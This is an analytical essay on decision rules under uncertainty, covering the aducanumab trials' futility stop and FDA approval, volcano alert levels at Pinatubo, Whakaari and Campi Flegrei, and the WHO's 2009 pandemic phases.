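Biogen's trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, had the same design and began a month apart in 2015. In total, 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's disease received a low dose of aducanumab, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse. The drug carried a risk of swelling or fluid in the brain, which scans showed in more than a third of the high-dose patients, though most of them had no symptoms.

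*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20 percent for both doses in both trials. To calculate this, the statisticians would assume that the drug's future effect would equal its average effect so far across the two trials. That assumption made sense only if the trials had similar results and later patients responded much as earlier ones had.

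The assumption about later patients was already doubtful. About two thirds of the participants carried a gene variant, ApoE ε4, that makes the swelling more likely, and Biogen had at first limited carriers' high dose to 6 mg per kg. In March 2017 it raised the limit to 10 mg per kg, the same as for everyone else. If the drug worked better at higher doses, as Biogen believed, later patients should have done better than earlier ones, but Biogen did not change the futility rule.

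By late December 2018 about half the patients had enrolled early enough to finish the 78 weeks, and an outside firm ran the analysis. The two trials had opposite results, and averaging them put both trials below the cutoff. The monitoring committee recommended stopping, and on 21 March 2019 Biogen announced that it was ending both trials.

Patients had kept coming to their appointments during the analysis, and neither they nor the staff who rated them knew who was getting the drug. The final dataset ran to 20 March and had 65 percent more observations than the interim one. The table compares high-dose patients with those on placebo.

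| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the interim analysis | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power, using both trials' average effect | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power, using each trial's own effect | 59% | 0% |
| Decline in the final data | 22% less | 2% more |
| Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

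In EMERGE, scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The high dose also did significantly better on all three secondary measures, with p-values from 0.049 to less than 0.001. ENGAGE showed no significant benefit on any of them.

Statisticians calculated EMERGE's 59 percent chance of success only after the trials had ended, at the FDA's request. Whether that figure would have kept EMERGE running depends on the wording of the futility rule, and the biostatistician Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, found two versions. In one, the trials were futile only if each had less than a 20 percent chance of success, so EMERGE's 59 percent would have kept both going. In the other, they were futile if the chance that both would succeed was below 20 percent, so both would still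 have stopped because ENGAGE had no chance of success.

### The dispute over approval

FDA officials sided with Biogen early. According to Gallo and Roychoudhury, the agency said at a meeting in June 2019 that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) includes July 2019 minutes from the first meeting of a "collaborative workstream" between the agency and the company. In October Biogen said it would apply for approval, which NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* called a surprising reversal. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complained in its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) that working so closely with the company had compromised the agency's review.

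Biogen's main explanation for the conflicting results was the dose. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE when the dose limit rose, so more of its patients had started on the lower limit. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* reports figures that Biogen presented in December 2019. Of the patients who enrolled before the change, 18 percent received all 14 doses at 10 mg per kg, compared with 49 percent of those who enrolled afterwards. The ENGAGE patients who received the most aducanumab also seemed to respond about as well as patients in EMERGE.

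The FDA's reviewers disagreed. The clinical reviewer thought EMERGE was persuasive enough for ordinary approval. The statistician, Tristan Massie, recommended against approval because Biogen had one positive trial and one negative trial, and no later exploration of the data could count as much as the planned analysis. Massie also suggested that EMERGE's result might be due to faster decline among placebo patients after the dosing change. The statistical reviewers wanted a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*.

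On 6 November 2020 the agency put four questions to its outside advisory committee. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that committee members repeatedly referred to Massie's review. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) gives the votes.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE strong evidence of effectiveness, viewed without regard for ENGAGE? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
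| Does PRIME, an earlier and smaller trial, support effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, by a different route called *accelerated approval*. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate, a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Here the surrogate was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and aducanumab had reduced it in both trials. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, the FDA official Dunn (2021) acknowledged to the committee's chair that the members had not directly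 discussed this route. ENGAGE complicated the case for using amyloid as a surrogate, because the high dose removed about five sixths as much amyloid there as in EMERGE but did not slow the patients' decline.

Several prominent committee members resigned, according to Emerson. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, then halved it in December 2021, the month the European Medicines Agency recommended against approval. In April 2022 Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, restricted coverage to patients in randomized trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was prioritizing other Alzheimer's drugs and had no new concerns about aducanumab's safety or effectiveness.

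### Did the rule cost a real finding?

Biogen's supporters could say that a badly specified rule had ended a trial that was about to succeed. Gallo and Roychoudhury note that when conditional power based on a trial's own results is above 50 percent, the trial will almost always succeed if the trend continues. They think the trials' conflicting results were a good reason to carry on, at least until another interim analysis. Paul Aisen, who chaired the trials' steering committee, went further and called futility analyses a "statistical misadventure". That seems too strong, because interim results can be so poor that nobody should ask patients to continue.

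Emerson, who strongly criticized the approval, also thought the futility rule was poor. He would have stopped the trials at the halfway point only if conditional power was below 1.5 percent in both. In the example above, a 1.5 percent cutoff stops a trial if the estimated benefit is below about 1.3 units, whereas a 20 percent cutoff stops it below 4.2. He would also have dropped the futility analysis once Biogen changed the dose. Biogen could have done that without seeing any results, since it knew about the new dose almost two years before the analysis. The board of the Women's Health Initiative would probably have accepted the dose change as a reason to amend a rule, because it came from outside the trial's results.

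On a less charitable reading, Biogen's change of mind is what advance rules are meant to prevent. A company that runs two trials of a useless drug has two chances of a lucky result, and if it can set the worse trial aside afterwards, it can present the lucky result as evidence that the drug works. Emerson estimates that choosing the better of two trials at least doubles the risk of a false positive, from about 1 percent to 2 percent in EMERGE's case. He says that when the FDA has relied on a single trial, it has historically looked for a p-value below 0.01, which EMERGE missed even before any correction.

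The dosing explanation is also weaker than it first appears. It came after the results, and the trials differed only modestly in the share of high-dose patients who received all 14 full doses (29 percent in EMERGE and 22 percent in ENGAGE). Within ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the low dose, which underdosing does not easily explain.

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues reply that the extra data were collected under blinded conditions and that they followed the original analysis plan, except that they left out data collected after the announcement. They add that the interim analysis used up none of the allowance for false positives, because it could not have led them to declare success. Emerson accepts that stopping for futility does not in itself change how to interpret a p-value. But he points out that a company able to revive a stopped trial could cheat by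 stopping while one trial was ahead, before its lead could shrink. He raises this only as a possibility, and thinks it unclear whether Biogen looked closely at the results before it stopped.

Other researchers have treated a futility stop as final. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* reports a test of another antibody against amyloid, in which the predicted chance of success was 6 percent, below the cutoff of 15 percent. The investigators stopped and labeled all their later analyses exploratory. They had less temptation to revisit the decision, since neither dose had shown any benefit.

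The evidence is good enough to judge the futility rule. People who disagreed about approving aducanumab agreed that the rule was bad, and Budd Haeberlein and colleagues concede that someone should have checked its assumptions before the trials stopped. But stopping early lost a real finding only if the drug works, and the two trials cannot settle that. Their final estimates are 0.42 points apart. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20 if the drug had the same effect in both trials, which is not rare enough to show that the trials really differed. Combining them gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. The drug may therefore do nothing, and its average effect is probably smaller than the half point that Biogen designed the trials to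 detect.

More data might have settled the question, but Biogen stopped the trials when only 55 percent of the patients had completed them, and the confirmatory trial ended without resolving it. Regulators have since approved two related antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, which makes EMERGE's result somewhat more plausible. Researchers were still disputing in 2026 whether drugs of this kind help patients at all.

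## Volcano alert levels at Pinatubo, Whakaari and Campi Flegrei

A *volcano alert level* is a number, word or color that sums up how restless a volcano is. Scientists usually base it on earthquakes, ground movement and escaping gas, and officials, airlines and tour companies then decide how to respond. Statisticians can calculate how often a stopping boundary will produce a false alarm, but volcanologists can rarely do the same for an alert level because volcanoes differ and many have not erupted since scientists began monitoring them.

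### Describing the volcano or prescribing an action

Some alert levels only describe the volcano's state, while others also prescribe actions. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has a descriptive scale that runs from normal through advisory and watch to warning. *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011) examines how the agency introduced this scale in 2006 to replace those its observatories had developed locally. A descriptive scale has an indicator, thresholds and a judge, but someone else has to decide what to do at each level.

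Volcanologists know more than a mayor about magma, but they have no special knowledge of the consequences of evacuating a city, and nobody elected them to decide whether it is justified. Most countries therefore leave evacuation decisions to civil authorities. In Indonesia, however, volcanologists increasingly recommend evacuations themselves.

The division is less clear in practice. In Fearnley's *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013), scientists at five USGS observatories described how they chose a level. They often found it hard to tell what a volcano was doing, and they also considered how changing the level would affect the people who relied on it. This may lead to better decisions, because the scientists learn from local officials what a warning will lead people to do. But an official who sees a low level can't tell whether the volcano is quiet or the scientists were worried about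 the consequences of raising it.

The volcanologist Paolo Papale would remove that uncertainty by having scientists state the probability of an eruption and leave the threshold for action to the authorities. His paper *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* argues that a system of levels implies an ability to predict that scientists' knowledge of the volcano does not support. A probability for a volcano with no recent eruptions is also largely expert opinion, but it reveals disagreement that an alert level can hide, since two experts who estimate 2 percent and 20 percent might both have agreed to "yellow".

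Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave people an eruption forecast for a hypothetical town and asked whether they would evacuate the town. Fewer people chose to evacuate it when the forecast gave the probability in words instead of numbers.

### When an evacuation is worth its cost

Once somebody has stated a probability, a simple rule can turn it into a decision. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, combined eruption forecasts with cost-benefit analysis. Let *C* be the cost of evacuating, *L* the loss that evacuation would avoid if the volcano erupted, and *p* the probability of an eruption while people are away. Evacuating costs *C* whatever happens. Staying costs *L* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*. Evacuation is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

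*p* > *C*/*L*.

As an invented example, suppose a three-month evacuation of 500,000 people costs €20,000 per person in housing and lost output, or €10 billion. An eruption would kill a tenth of them if they stayed, and the government values preventing a death at €3 million, so the avoidable loss is 50,000 × €3 million, or €150 billion. Evacuation is then justified when the probability of an eruption exceeds 10/150, or 6.7 percent. People should stay at a probability of 4 percent, when the expected loss from staying is €6 billion, and leave at 10 percent, when it is €15 billion.

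Woo (2008) expressed the same criterion as the proportion of evacuees who owe their lives to the decision. That is easier to explain to the public than a ratio of two sums of money. In the example, evacuation is worthwhile if it is expected to save at least one evacuee in 150, since €3 million divided by €20,000 is 150.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs, rising to 33 percent if an eruption would kill only 2 percent of those who stayed. The rule therefore still relies on judgment, but it requires people to write their judgments down before the crisis, when they have less reason to adjust them. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), who applied the approach to Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei in Italy, complained that officials had been managing volcanic risk without effectively measuring it.

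A government that follows the rule will order many evacuations that turn out to be unnecessary. At a probability of exactly 6.7 percent, 14 evacuations in 15 would end without an eruption. Each would be a false alarm to the people who had left home, even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, and some of them might refuse to leave next time. The basic rule has no term for this lost trust. If *T* is its cost, incurred only when no eruption follows, the condition becomes

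*p* > (*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*).

Setting *T* at €5 billion raises the threshold in the example from 6.7 to 9.7 percent. Nobody knows the true value of *T*, so an official who dislikes evacuations can choose a value large enough to justify not ordering one.

A 20 percent chance of eruption spread evenly over ten years is only about 0.6 percent in any three months, so officials following the rule would not evacuate in any of them. That is reasonable if scientists expect to see the probability rise in time to get people out, but dangerous if the volcano may erupt without much further warning. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) considers places such as Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field. The next eruption there could break out at a new site, so officials have to decide whom to move as well as when.

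### Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km of the summit, and a USGS team joined PHIVOLCS later that month. The two groups had no alert scale for Pinatubo, so they wrote one during the crisis and issued it on 13 May.

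| Level | Signs | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No imminent eruption |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Possible eruption eventually |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Possible eruption within two weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest, such as continuous tremor | Possible eruption within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | |

The scale described the volcano's activity, but levels 3 and 4 also included time frames, so officials knew how long they might have before an eruption. The scientists also recommended how far to evacuate. Because a volcano may fall quiet just before it erupts, the scale included waiting periods for lowering the alert level after activity decreased. These were a week for going from level 4 to level 3, and 72 hours for going from 3 to 2.

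At the end of May, Pinatubo's output of sulfur dioxide, a gas that escapes from magma, fell sharply after increasing about tenfold in two weeks. This could have meant that the magma was running out of gas and the danger was passing, or that something had blocked the gas's route to the surface and pressure was building. Earthquakes were continuing, and the scientists took the more dangerous possibility seriously. They raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June and to level 4 on 7 June.

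On 7 June the scientists announced that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, but the first large explosions came on 12 June. By 9 June the volcano was giving off ash, the scientists had declared level 5, and the recommended evacuation radius had grown to 20 km, though a resident who had left on the 7th could have concluded by then that it was a false alarm. The radius grew to 30 km after the explosions on the 12th. PHIVOLCS extended it to 40 km during the main eruption on 15 June, which was one of the largest of the twentieth century.

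About 60,000 people had left the area within 30 km by then, including most of the staff and families at the American Clark Air Base. The USGS later estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives and $250 million in property. The agency was assessing its own work, but the estimate is plausible because avalanches of hot gas and ash swept through places where people had been living a few weeks earlier. About 350 people died in the eruption, most of them when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon that arrived the same day. Disease in the evacuation camps killed many more, and a calculation of evacuation costs based on housing and lost output would not include those deaths.

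The alert levels worked at Pinatubo partly because the volcano went from its first explosions to its main eruption in ten weeks, and the signs intensified quickly near the end. If it had stayed at level 3 for a year, the evacuees would have had to spend that year in the camps or go home.

### Whakaari

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tourists used to visit by boat and helicopter. On 18 November 2019 GNS Science, the government research institute that monitored it, raised the alert level from 1 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 meant moderate to heightened unrest, and GNS said eruptions were more likely than usual. On 9 December the volcano erupted while 47 people were on the island. Twenty-two of them died, and most of the survivors had severe burns.

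Whakaari's alert level had risen to 2 three weeks before the eruption, but New Zealand's scale only described volcanic activity and did not require anyone to stop the tours at that level. In early December, GNS also advised that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors, although it warned that this could change. Tour operators could reasonably read this advice as permission to continue, and they had a financial reason to do so.

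Level 2 was the highest level for a volcano that was not erupting, and levels 3 to 5 were for eruptions of increasing size. After 18 November, the scientists therefore had no higher level they could use to warn visitors before an eruption began. The scale worked better for pilots, mainland residents and others at a distance, who could still act once an eruption had started, unlike people standing in the crater. GNS had a stricter procedure for its own staff, which used an estimated probability of eruption to decide whether fieldwork on the island was too dangerous, but nobody required the tour companies to use it.

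WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, charged ten organizations and three individuals in 2020. Six of the organizations pleaded guilty, including the main boat operator, White Island Tours, and GNS, whose offense concerned the safety of the helicopter pilots it hired. Courts dismissed the charges against three other organizations and the three individuals, brothers whose family owned Whakaari. An independent review found in 2021 that WorkSafe's own oversight of tours to the island had fallen short of good practice.

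That left Whakaari Management, the brothers' company, which sold tour operators access to the island. Judge Evangelos Thomas convicted it in October 2023, finding that it should have sought expert advice on the risk and stopped the tours until it had that advice. He later ordered the company to pay the victims and their families NZ$4.88 million, out of about NZ$10 million from all the defendants. The High Court overturned the conviction in February 2025, ruling that the company had granted access but had not managed or controlled the tours on the island.

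The High Court's decision shows how hard it can be, even after 22 deaths, to establish who had the duty to stop an activity when the alert system did not assign that duty. GNS described the volcano, the owner licensed the visits, WorkSafe regulated the operators, and the operators decided each morning whether to sail. The decision was about one statute, and it does not mean that nobody should have acted. Whakaari has remained active, and SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reported another change in the alert level in November.

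### Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei, or the Phlegraean Fields, is a wide volcanic basin on the western edge of Naples. Its last eruption, in 1538, built a hill 130 meters high within days. About 500,000 people now live in the *red zone*, the area that fast-moving avalanches of hot gas and ash could reach. The basin's ground rises and sinks over years, a movement called *bradyseism*, and usually produces earthquakes as it rises.

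The people of Pozzuoli, the town at the center of the basin, have already been evacuated twice without an eruption following. Officials moved about 3,000 people out of its oldest quarter in 1970, and about 40,000 left the town center in 1983 and 1984. According to the Civil Protection Department's *Phlegraean Fields*, the ground rose more than three meters in total during the two crises. Then it began to sink. Many families never returned, because the authorities had rehoused them on the outskirts.

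Whether the 1980s evacuation was a false alarm depends on which danger it was meant to avoid. No eruption came, but earthquakes had badly damaged the buildings, and some residents might have died if they had stayed. Residents who remember losing their homes may still count it as a false alarm, and their memory is the sort of harm that *T* stands for.

The ground began rising again in 2005, and the Civil Protection Department raised the alert level from green to yellow in 2012. The level has stayed at yellow since. Pozzuoli had risen about 163.5 cm by the end of March 2026, according to the department's *The current crisis* (2026). Each year's strongest earthquake was magnitude 4.2 in 2023, 4.4 in 2024 and 4.6 in 2025.

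In October 2023 the Major Risks Commission, the scientific body that advises the department, concluded that magma deep underground was the root cause of the unrest. It kept the level at yellow because it had no proof that the magma was rising. But it told the government to prepare for a rapid move to a higher level, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci*. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to raise the alert. If the burden had been on those who wanted to stay at yellow, the commission could have moved to orange on the same data because it could not rule out rising magma.

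There were economic reasons to prefer yellow. Euronews (2023) reported that the authorities in Rome had discussed orange and rejected it, to the relief of the tourism industry. That relief shows how much resistance an early move to orange would have met, but it does not show that the industry influenced the commission, whose stated reason was scientific.

#### What orange would require

The commission called for new alert levels in May 2024, and a working group of scientists and officials produced a draft by January 2025. When the commission reviewed the draft in March, the head of civil protection, Fabio Ciciliano, told Italian television that the four colors might be too coarse to reflect changes in the volcano. Raicaldo (2025) quotes him as saying that orange was still far off. The new levels took effect on 30 October 2025 and divide yellow and orange into two steps each. The department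 put Campi Flegrei on the upper step of yellow, "medium unrest". Some of the criteria from the Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) appear below. The table also has criteria for gas and groundwater.

| Level | Uplift | Earthquakes | Probability of eruption | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, low unrest | Low rate | Sporadic and weak | Low | Not definable |
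| Yellow, medium unrest | Average rate | Frequent, sporadically magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium-low | Not definable |
| Orange, high unrest | Medium-high rate | Very frequent, repeatedly 4 to 4.5 | Medium | Weeks to years |
| Orange, very high unrest | Rapid | Some of magnitude 4.5 to 5 | Medium-high | Weeks to years |
| Red, pre-eruptive | Rapid | Extremely frequent, up to 5 | Very high | Hours or days |

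The table gives numerical thresholds only for earthquakes. It does not define an "average" or "medium-high" rate of uplift in millimeters per month, and it has no rule for cases where the indicators point to different levels. It gives the probability of eruption in words, so nobody can compare it with a threshold such as 6.7 percent.

Unlike New Zealand's scale, the Italian system lists actions for each step. Orange corresponds to *pre-alarm*. According to the Civil Protection Department's *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025), the government would then declare a national emergency, start evacuating hospitals and prisons, and restrict tourism and large events. Residents could leave with financial help from the state. At red, everyone in the red zone would have to leave.

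The Vesuvius Observatory, part of the national geophysics institute INGV, and other research centers supply the data for the decision. The Major Risks Commission gives its opinion, and the Civil Protection Department sets the color in coordination with the regional government. Only the prime minister can declare pre-alarm or alarm, so the costly actions need a politician's approval even when the scientists and the department agree on the level.

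That approval is harder to give because orange may last for years, and hospitals can't easily stay empty for that long. But waiting for red is risky, because the evacuation plan needs 72 hours. The Civil Protection Department's *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields* allows 12 hours to prepare, 48 for people to leave and 12 as a safety margin. If the pre-eruptive stage lasted only hours, the volcano would erupt while people were still on the road. Scientists know that the volcano may not go through the colors in order, and the department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività* (2025) allows a jump straight to red from any other level.

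#### The earthquake of July 2026

On 31 July 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck near Pozzuoli, the strongest since the ground began rising in 2005. It forced 2,129 people from their homes, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Campi Flegrei* (2026). The 2025 table first lists earthquakes between magnitude 4.5 and 5 at the upper step of orange, but the alert level stayed yellow. Sky TG24's *Campi Flegrei, possono arrivare scosse più forti?* (2026) reported that nothing pointed to an imminent eruption.

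Fabio Florindo, the president of INGV, said that a single earthquake, even one this strong, was not enough to indicate a change in the volcano's state. He said scientists judge this from earthquakes, ground movement, gas and other measurements together. Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the Vesuvius Observatory, was more worried. Speaking for himself and not for INGV, he told Limoncelli (*Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte*, 2026) that pressure inside the volcano was increasing, and with it the risk of an eruption.

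Florindo's position fits the other evidence. Uplift had exceeded 30 mm a month at times in earlier years, but since February 2026 it had averaged about 10 mm, according to the Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026) of 13 October. The magnitude of July's earthquake was also uncertain. The bulletin gives a margin of 0.3 for the strongest earthquake in the week it covers, and the same margin would put July's between 4.4 and 5.0, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. Although the earthquakes pointed towards orange, the uplift did not, so an unbiased scientist could defend yellow.

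The department could use the same defense next time, because a single earthquake of magnitude 4.8 or 4.9 would not prove a change of state either. The table already had this problem when it took effect, because the 4.6 earthquake of June 2025 was above the range for yellow and the department declared yellow anyway. Those decisions may all have been right. But the department has not published how many strong earthquakes, or what rate of uplift, would be enough for orange, so people outside it can't tell whether it is weighing all the evidence soundly or gradually loosening its standard.

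In mid-October the observatory saw no sign of a significant change in the short term. The government has meanwhile put money into reducing the danger from earthquakes, which doesn't depend on the alert level. Montagna (2026) reports in *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei* that a decree published in November provides €1 billion over ten years, including grants for housing, and keeps a special commissioner in place until 2036. Stronger buildings would protect people from earthquakes, but not from an eruption.

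## The World Health Organization's pandemic phases and emergency declarations

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase alert scale for influenza. The criterion for the top phase was clearer than any of the criteria for uplift in Campi Flegrei's table. It measured how far a virus had spread, but many people assumed it measured how deadly the virus was. The WHO also has a more general alarm, the *public health emergency of international concern*, which covers any disease and leaves much more to judgment.

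### The six phases

| Phase | What the WHO had to find | Date declared in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus known to have infected people | |
| 2 | An animal virus that has infected people | |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community outbreaks | |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain community-level outbreaks | 27 April |
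| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | 29 April |
| 6 | The same in at least one more country, in a different WHO region | 11 June |

The WHO divides its members into six regions. Mexico, the United States and Chile all belong to the Americas, so a virus could spread through that whole region and the alert would stay at phase 5. Sustained outbreaks in one country in Europe or Asia would then be enough for phase 6. The number of deaths did not affect the phase. Doshi (2011) pointed out in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that the phases, unlike hurricane categories, did not track severity.

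### April to June 2009

On 18 April 2009 the United States notified the WHO that two boys had caught a new strain of H1N1 influenza, soon known as swine flu. A committee of outside experts met a week later, and the WHO declared an international emergency, according to *Global health security and the International Health Regulations*. The early reports were frightening. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* cites one group of hospital patients in which 6.5 percent became critically ill and 41 percent of the critically ill patients died.

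The WHO went from phase 3 to phase 5 in a few days, then took six weeks to reach phase 6. The criterion for phase 6 was arguably met in mid-May, when Japan, which is in the Western Pacific region, found more than a hundred cases around Kobe and Osaka, many of them in school students who had not been abroad. But the outbreak was concentrated in schools, and the guidelines did not specify how many cases or weeks made an outbreak "sustained" or "community-level", so the WHO could say that it had not yet seen wider spread.

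At the WHO's annual assembly that month, governments including Britain, Japan and China asked it to consider severity before declaring phase 6. Britain and Japan both had outbreaks that might have triggered the declaration. Keiji Fukuda, the official in charge of the influenza response, then said that the WHO would look for signs of a substantially greater risk of harm to people. According to Doshi, the WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases but decided this would be too complex. The WHO also worried that declaring phase 6 could cause unnecessary panic.

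By early June, Australia had more than a thousand cases, and the argument about schools no longer held. The director-general, Margaret Chan, consulted the most affected countries and declared phase 6 on 11 June. By then, laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries. Chan said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

Chan did not follow the governments' advice to make phase 6 depend on severity, but the WHO did wait when the evidence was ambiguous. Harvey Fineberg, who later chaired the official review of the response, thought the WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The delay probably did little harm, because countries were already responding to the virus. Six weeks in phase 5 would have been harder to defend if the strain had been deadlier.

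### What phase 6 set off

Several European governments had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that would take effect if the WHO declared phase 6. Britain, for example, had made agreements with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter in 2007 to secure enough vaccine for its whole population. The contracts gave governments priority, which mattered because vaccine takes months to produce and manufacturers could not supply everyone at once.

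They also meant that declaring phase 6, a statement about where a virus was spreading, could commit governments to spending large sums. The WHO made the declaration but governments paid for the vaccine, so a government that thought the disease was mild now had a reason to lobby the WHO to delay. Schelling's buyer had a similar problem, because the seller could try to persuade the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

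A government can be right to buy vaccine for a pandemic that turns out to be mild. Suppose, to invent an example, that £1 billion of vaccine would save 20,000 lives in a severe pandemic and almost none in a mild one. If the government values a life at £2 million, the avoidable loss is £40 billion. Under Marzocchi and Woo's rule for evacuations, the order is worthwhile if the chance of a severe pandemic is above 2.5 percent. At that probability, 39 orders in 40 would be unnecessary.

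But the government needed an estimate of that chance, and phase 6 did not provide one. It could have used the declaration as a prompt to make its own estimate and then decide whether to buy. Another option was a break clause. Britain's agreement with Baxter had one, but its agreement with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so the government had to negotiate to reduce an order it no longer needed.

### The dispute over the definition

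Since 2003 the WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed this wording on 4 May 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about it. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, later cited the removal as evidence that the WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe.

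The WHO replied that the sentence was a description and had never been part of the formal definition. It said the text had been on its website "for some months", though Doshi found it had been at the top of the page for more than six years. A WHO spokesperson accepted blame for confusing descriptions with definitions.

Doshi concluded that the WHO had not changed its definition of pandemic influenza because it had never had one. Its 1999, 2005 and 2009 guidelines defined only the pandemic phases, but those definitions had changed. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza virus, which H1N1 was not. The 2009 guidelines required only a new *reassortant*, a virus that combines genes from different strains. The H1N1 outbreak would not have counted as a pandemic under the 2005 guidelines, which undermines the WHO's claim that its criteria were "hard to bend".

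The accusation that the WHO loosened its threshold in order to declare a pandemic is weak. The WHO said it had settled the new guidelines in February 2009, two months before anyone identified the virus, so it could not have written them to fit this outbreak. It edited its web page during the outbreak, but the sentence it removed played no part in the decision to declare phase 6. Only the proposal to add severity would have changed the rule in response to the evidence, and it would have made a declaration less likely.

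Doshi's stronger complaint is that the WHO had taught governments to expect a catastrophe. In a 2005 leaflet, it said that "large numbers of deaths will occur" in a pandemic. Governments wrote separate plans for pandemic and seasonal influenza because they assumed that a pandemic would be much worse. The WHO then activated those plans based on spread, regardless of severity, and spread was a poor proxy for the danger that most of the plans were meant to address.

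He also argues that few people would need convincing to act if a severe pandemic came. That may be true once hospitals are full, but a government that waited until then to order vaccine would receive it months too late.

#### The Fineberg review

The WHO appointed Fineberg's committee to review its handling of the pandemic. CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011) reported that the committee's draft findings rejected the criticism that the WHO had overstated the threat. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but it faulted the WHO for not clearing up the confusion over the definition and for being reluctant to admit that it had helped cause that confusion. *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reported that the committee also called the definition and phases "needlessly complex" and criticized the WHO for keeping its advisers' names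 secret.

The WHO said it withheld the advisers' names to protect them from outside pressure. A clinical trial's monitoring committee also works in private, but the sponsor knows who its members are and can check their financial ties. In 2009 outsiders could not check the ties of the people advising on phase 6, even though the decision would oblige some governments to pay vaccine companies. Secrecy may have protected the advisers from lobbying, but it also made suspicions about them impossible to disprove at the time.

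Fineberg's committee recommended that the WHO measure the severity of every influenza epidemic but continue to define a pandemic by its spread. With both measures, governments would not have to respond to a mild pandemic in the same way as to a deadly one.

Estimates of deaths range from 105,700 to 395,600, similar to a fairly mild influenza season (CIDRAP News, *Fineberg*). The victims were younger than usual, so they lost more years of life. Phase 6 accurately described the spread, and whether it was a false alarm depends on what actions a government had tied to it. The WHO moved to the post-pandemic phase on 10 August 2010, when the virus was behaving more like seasonal influenza (Turner, Doherty and Kelso, 2010, *Q&A*).

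### Separating the global phase from national action

In interim guidance in 2013, the WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global situation as a continuum, and the WHO told each country to base its actions on an assessment of its own risk. The final version, in 2017, kept national actions separate from the global phases. The WHO also introduced a method for assessing severity, based on how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it affects health services and society.

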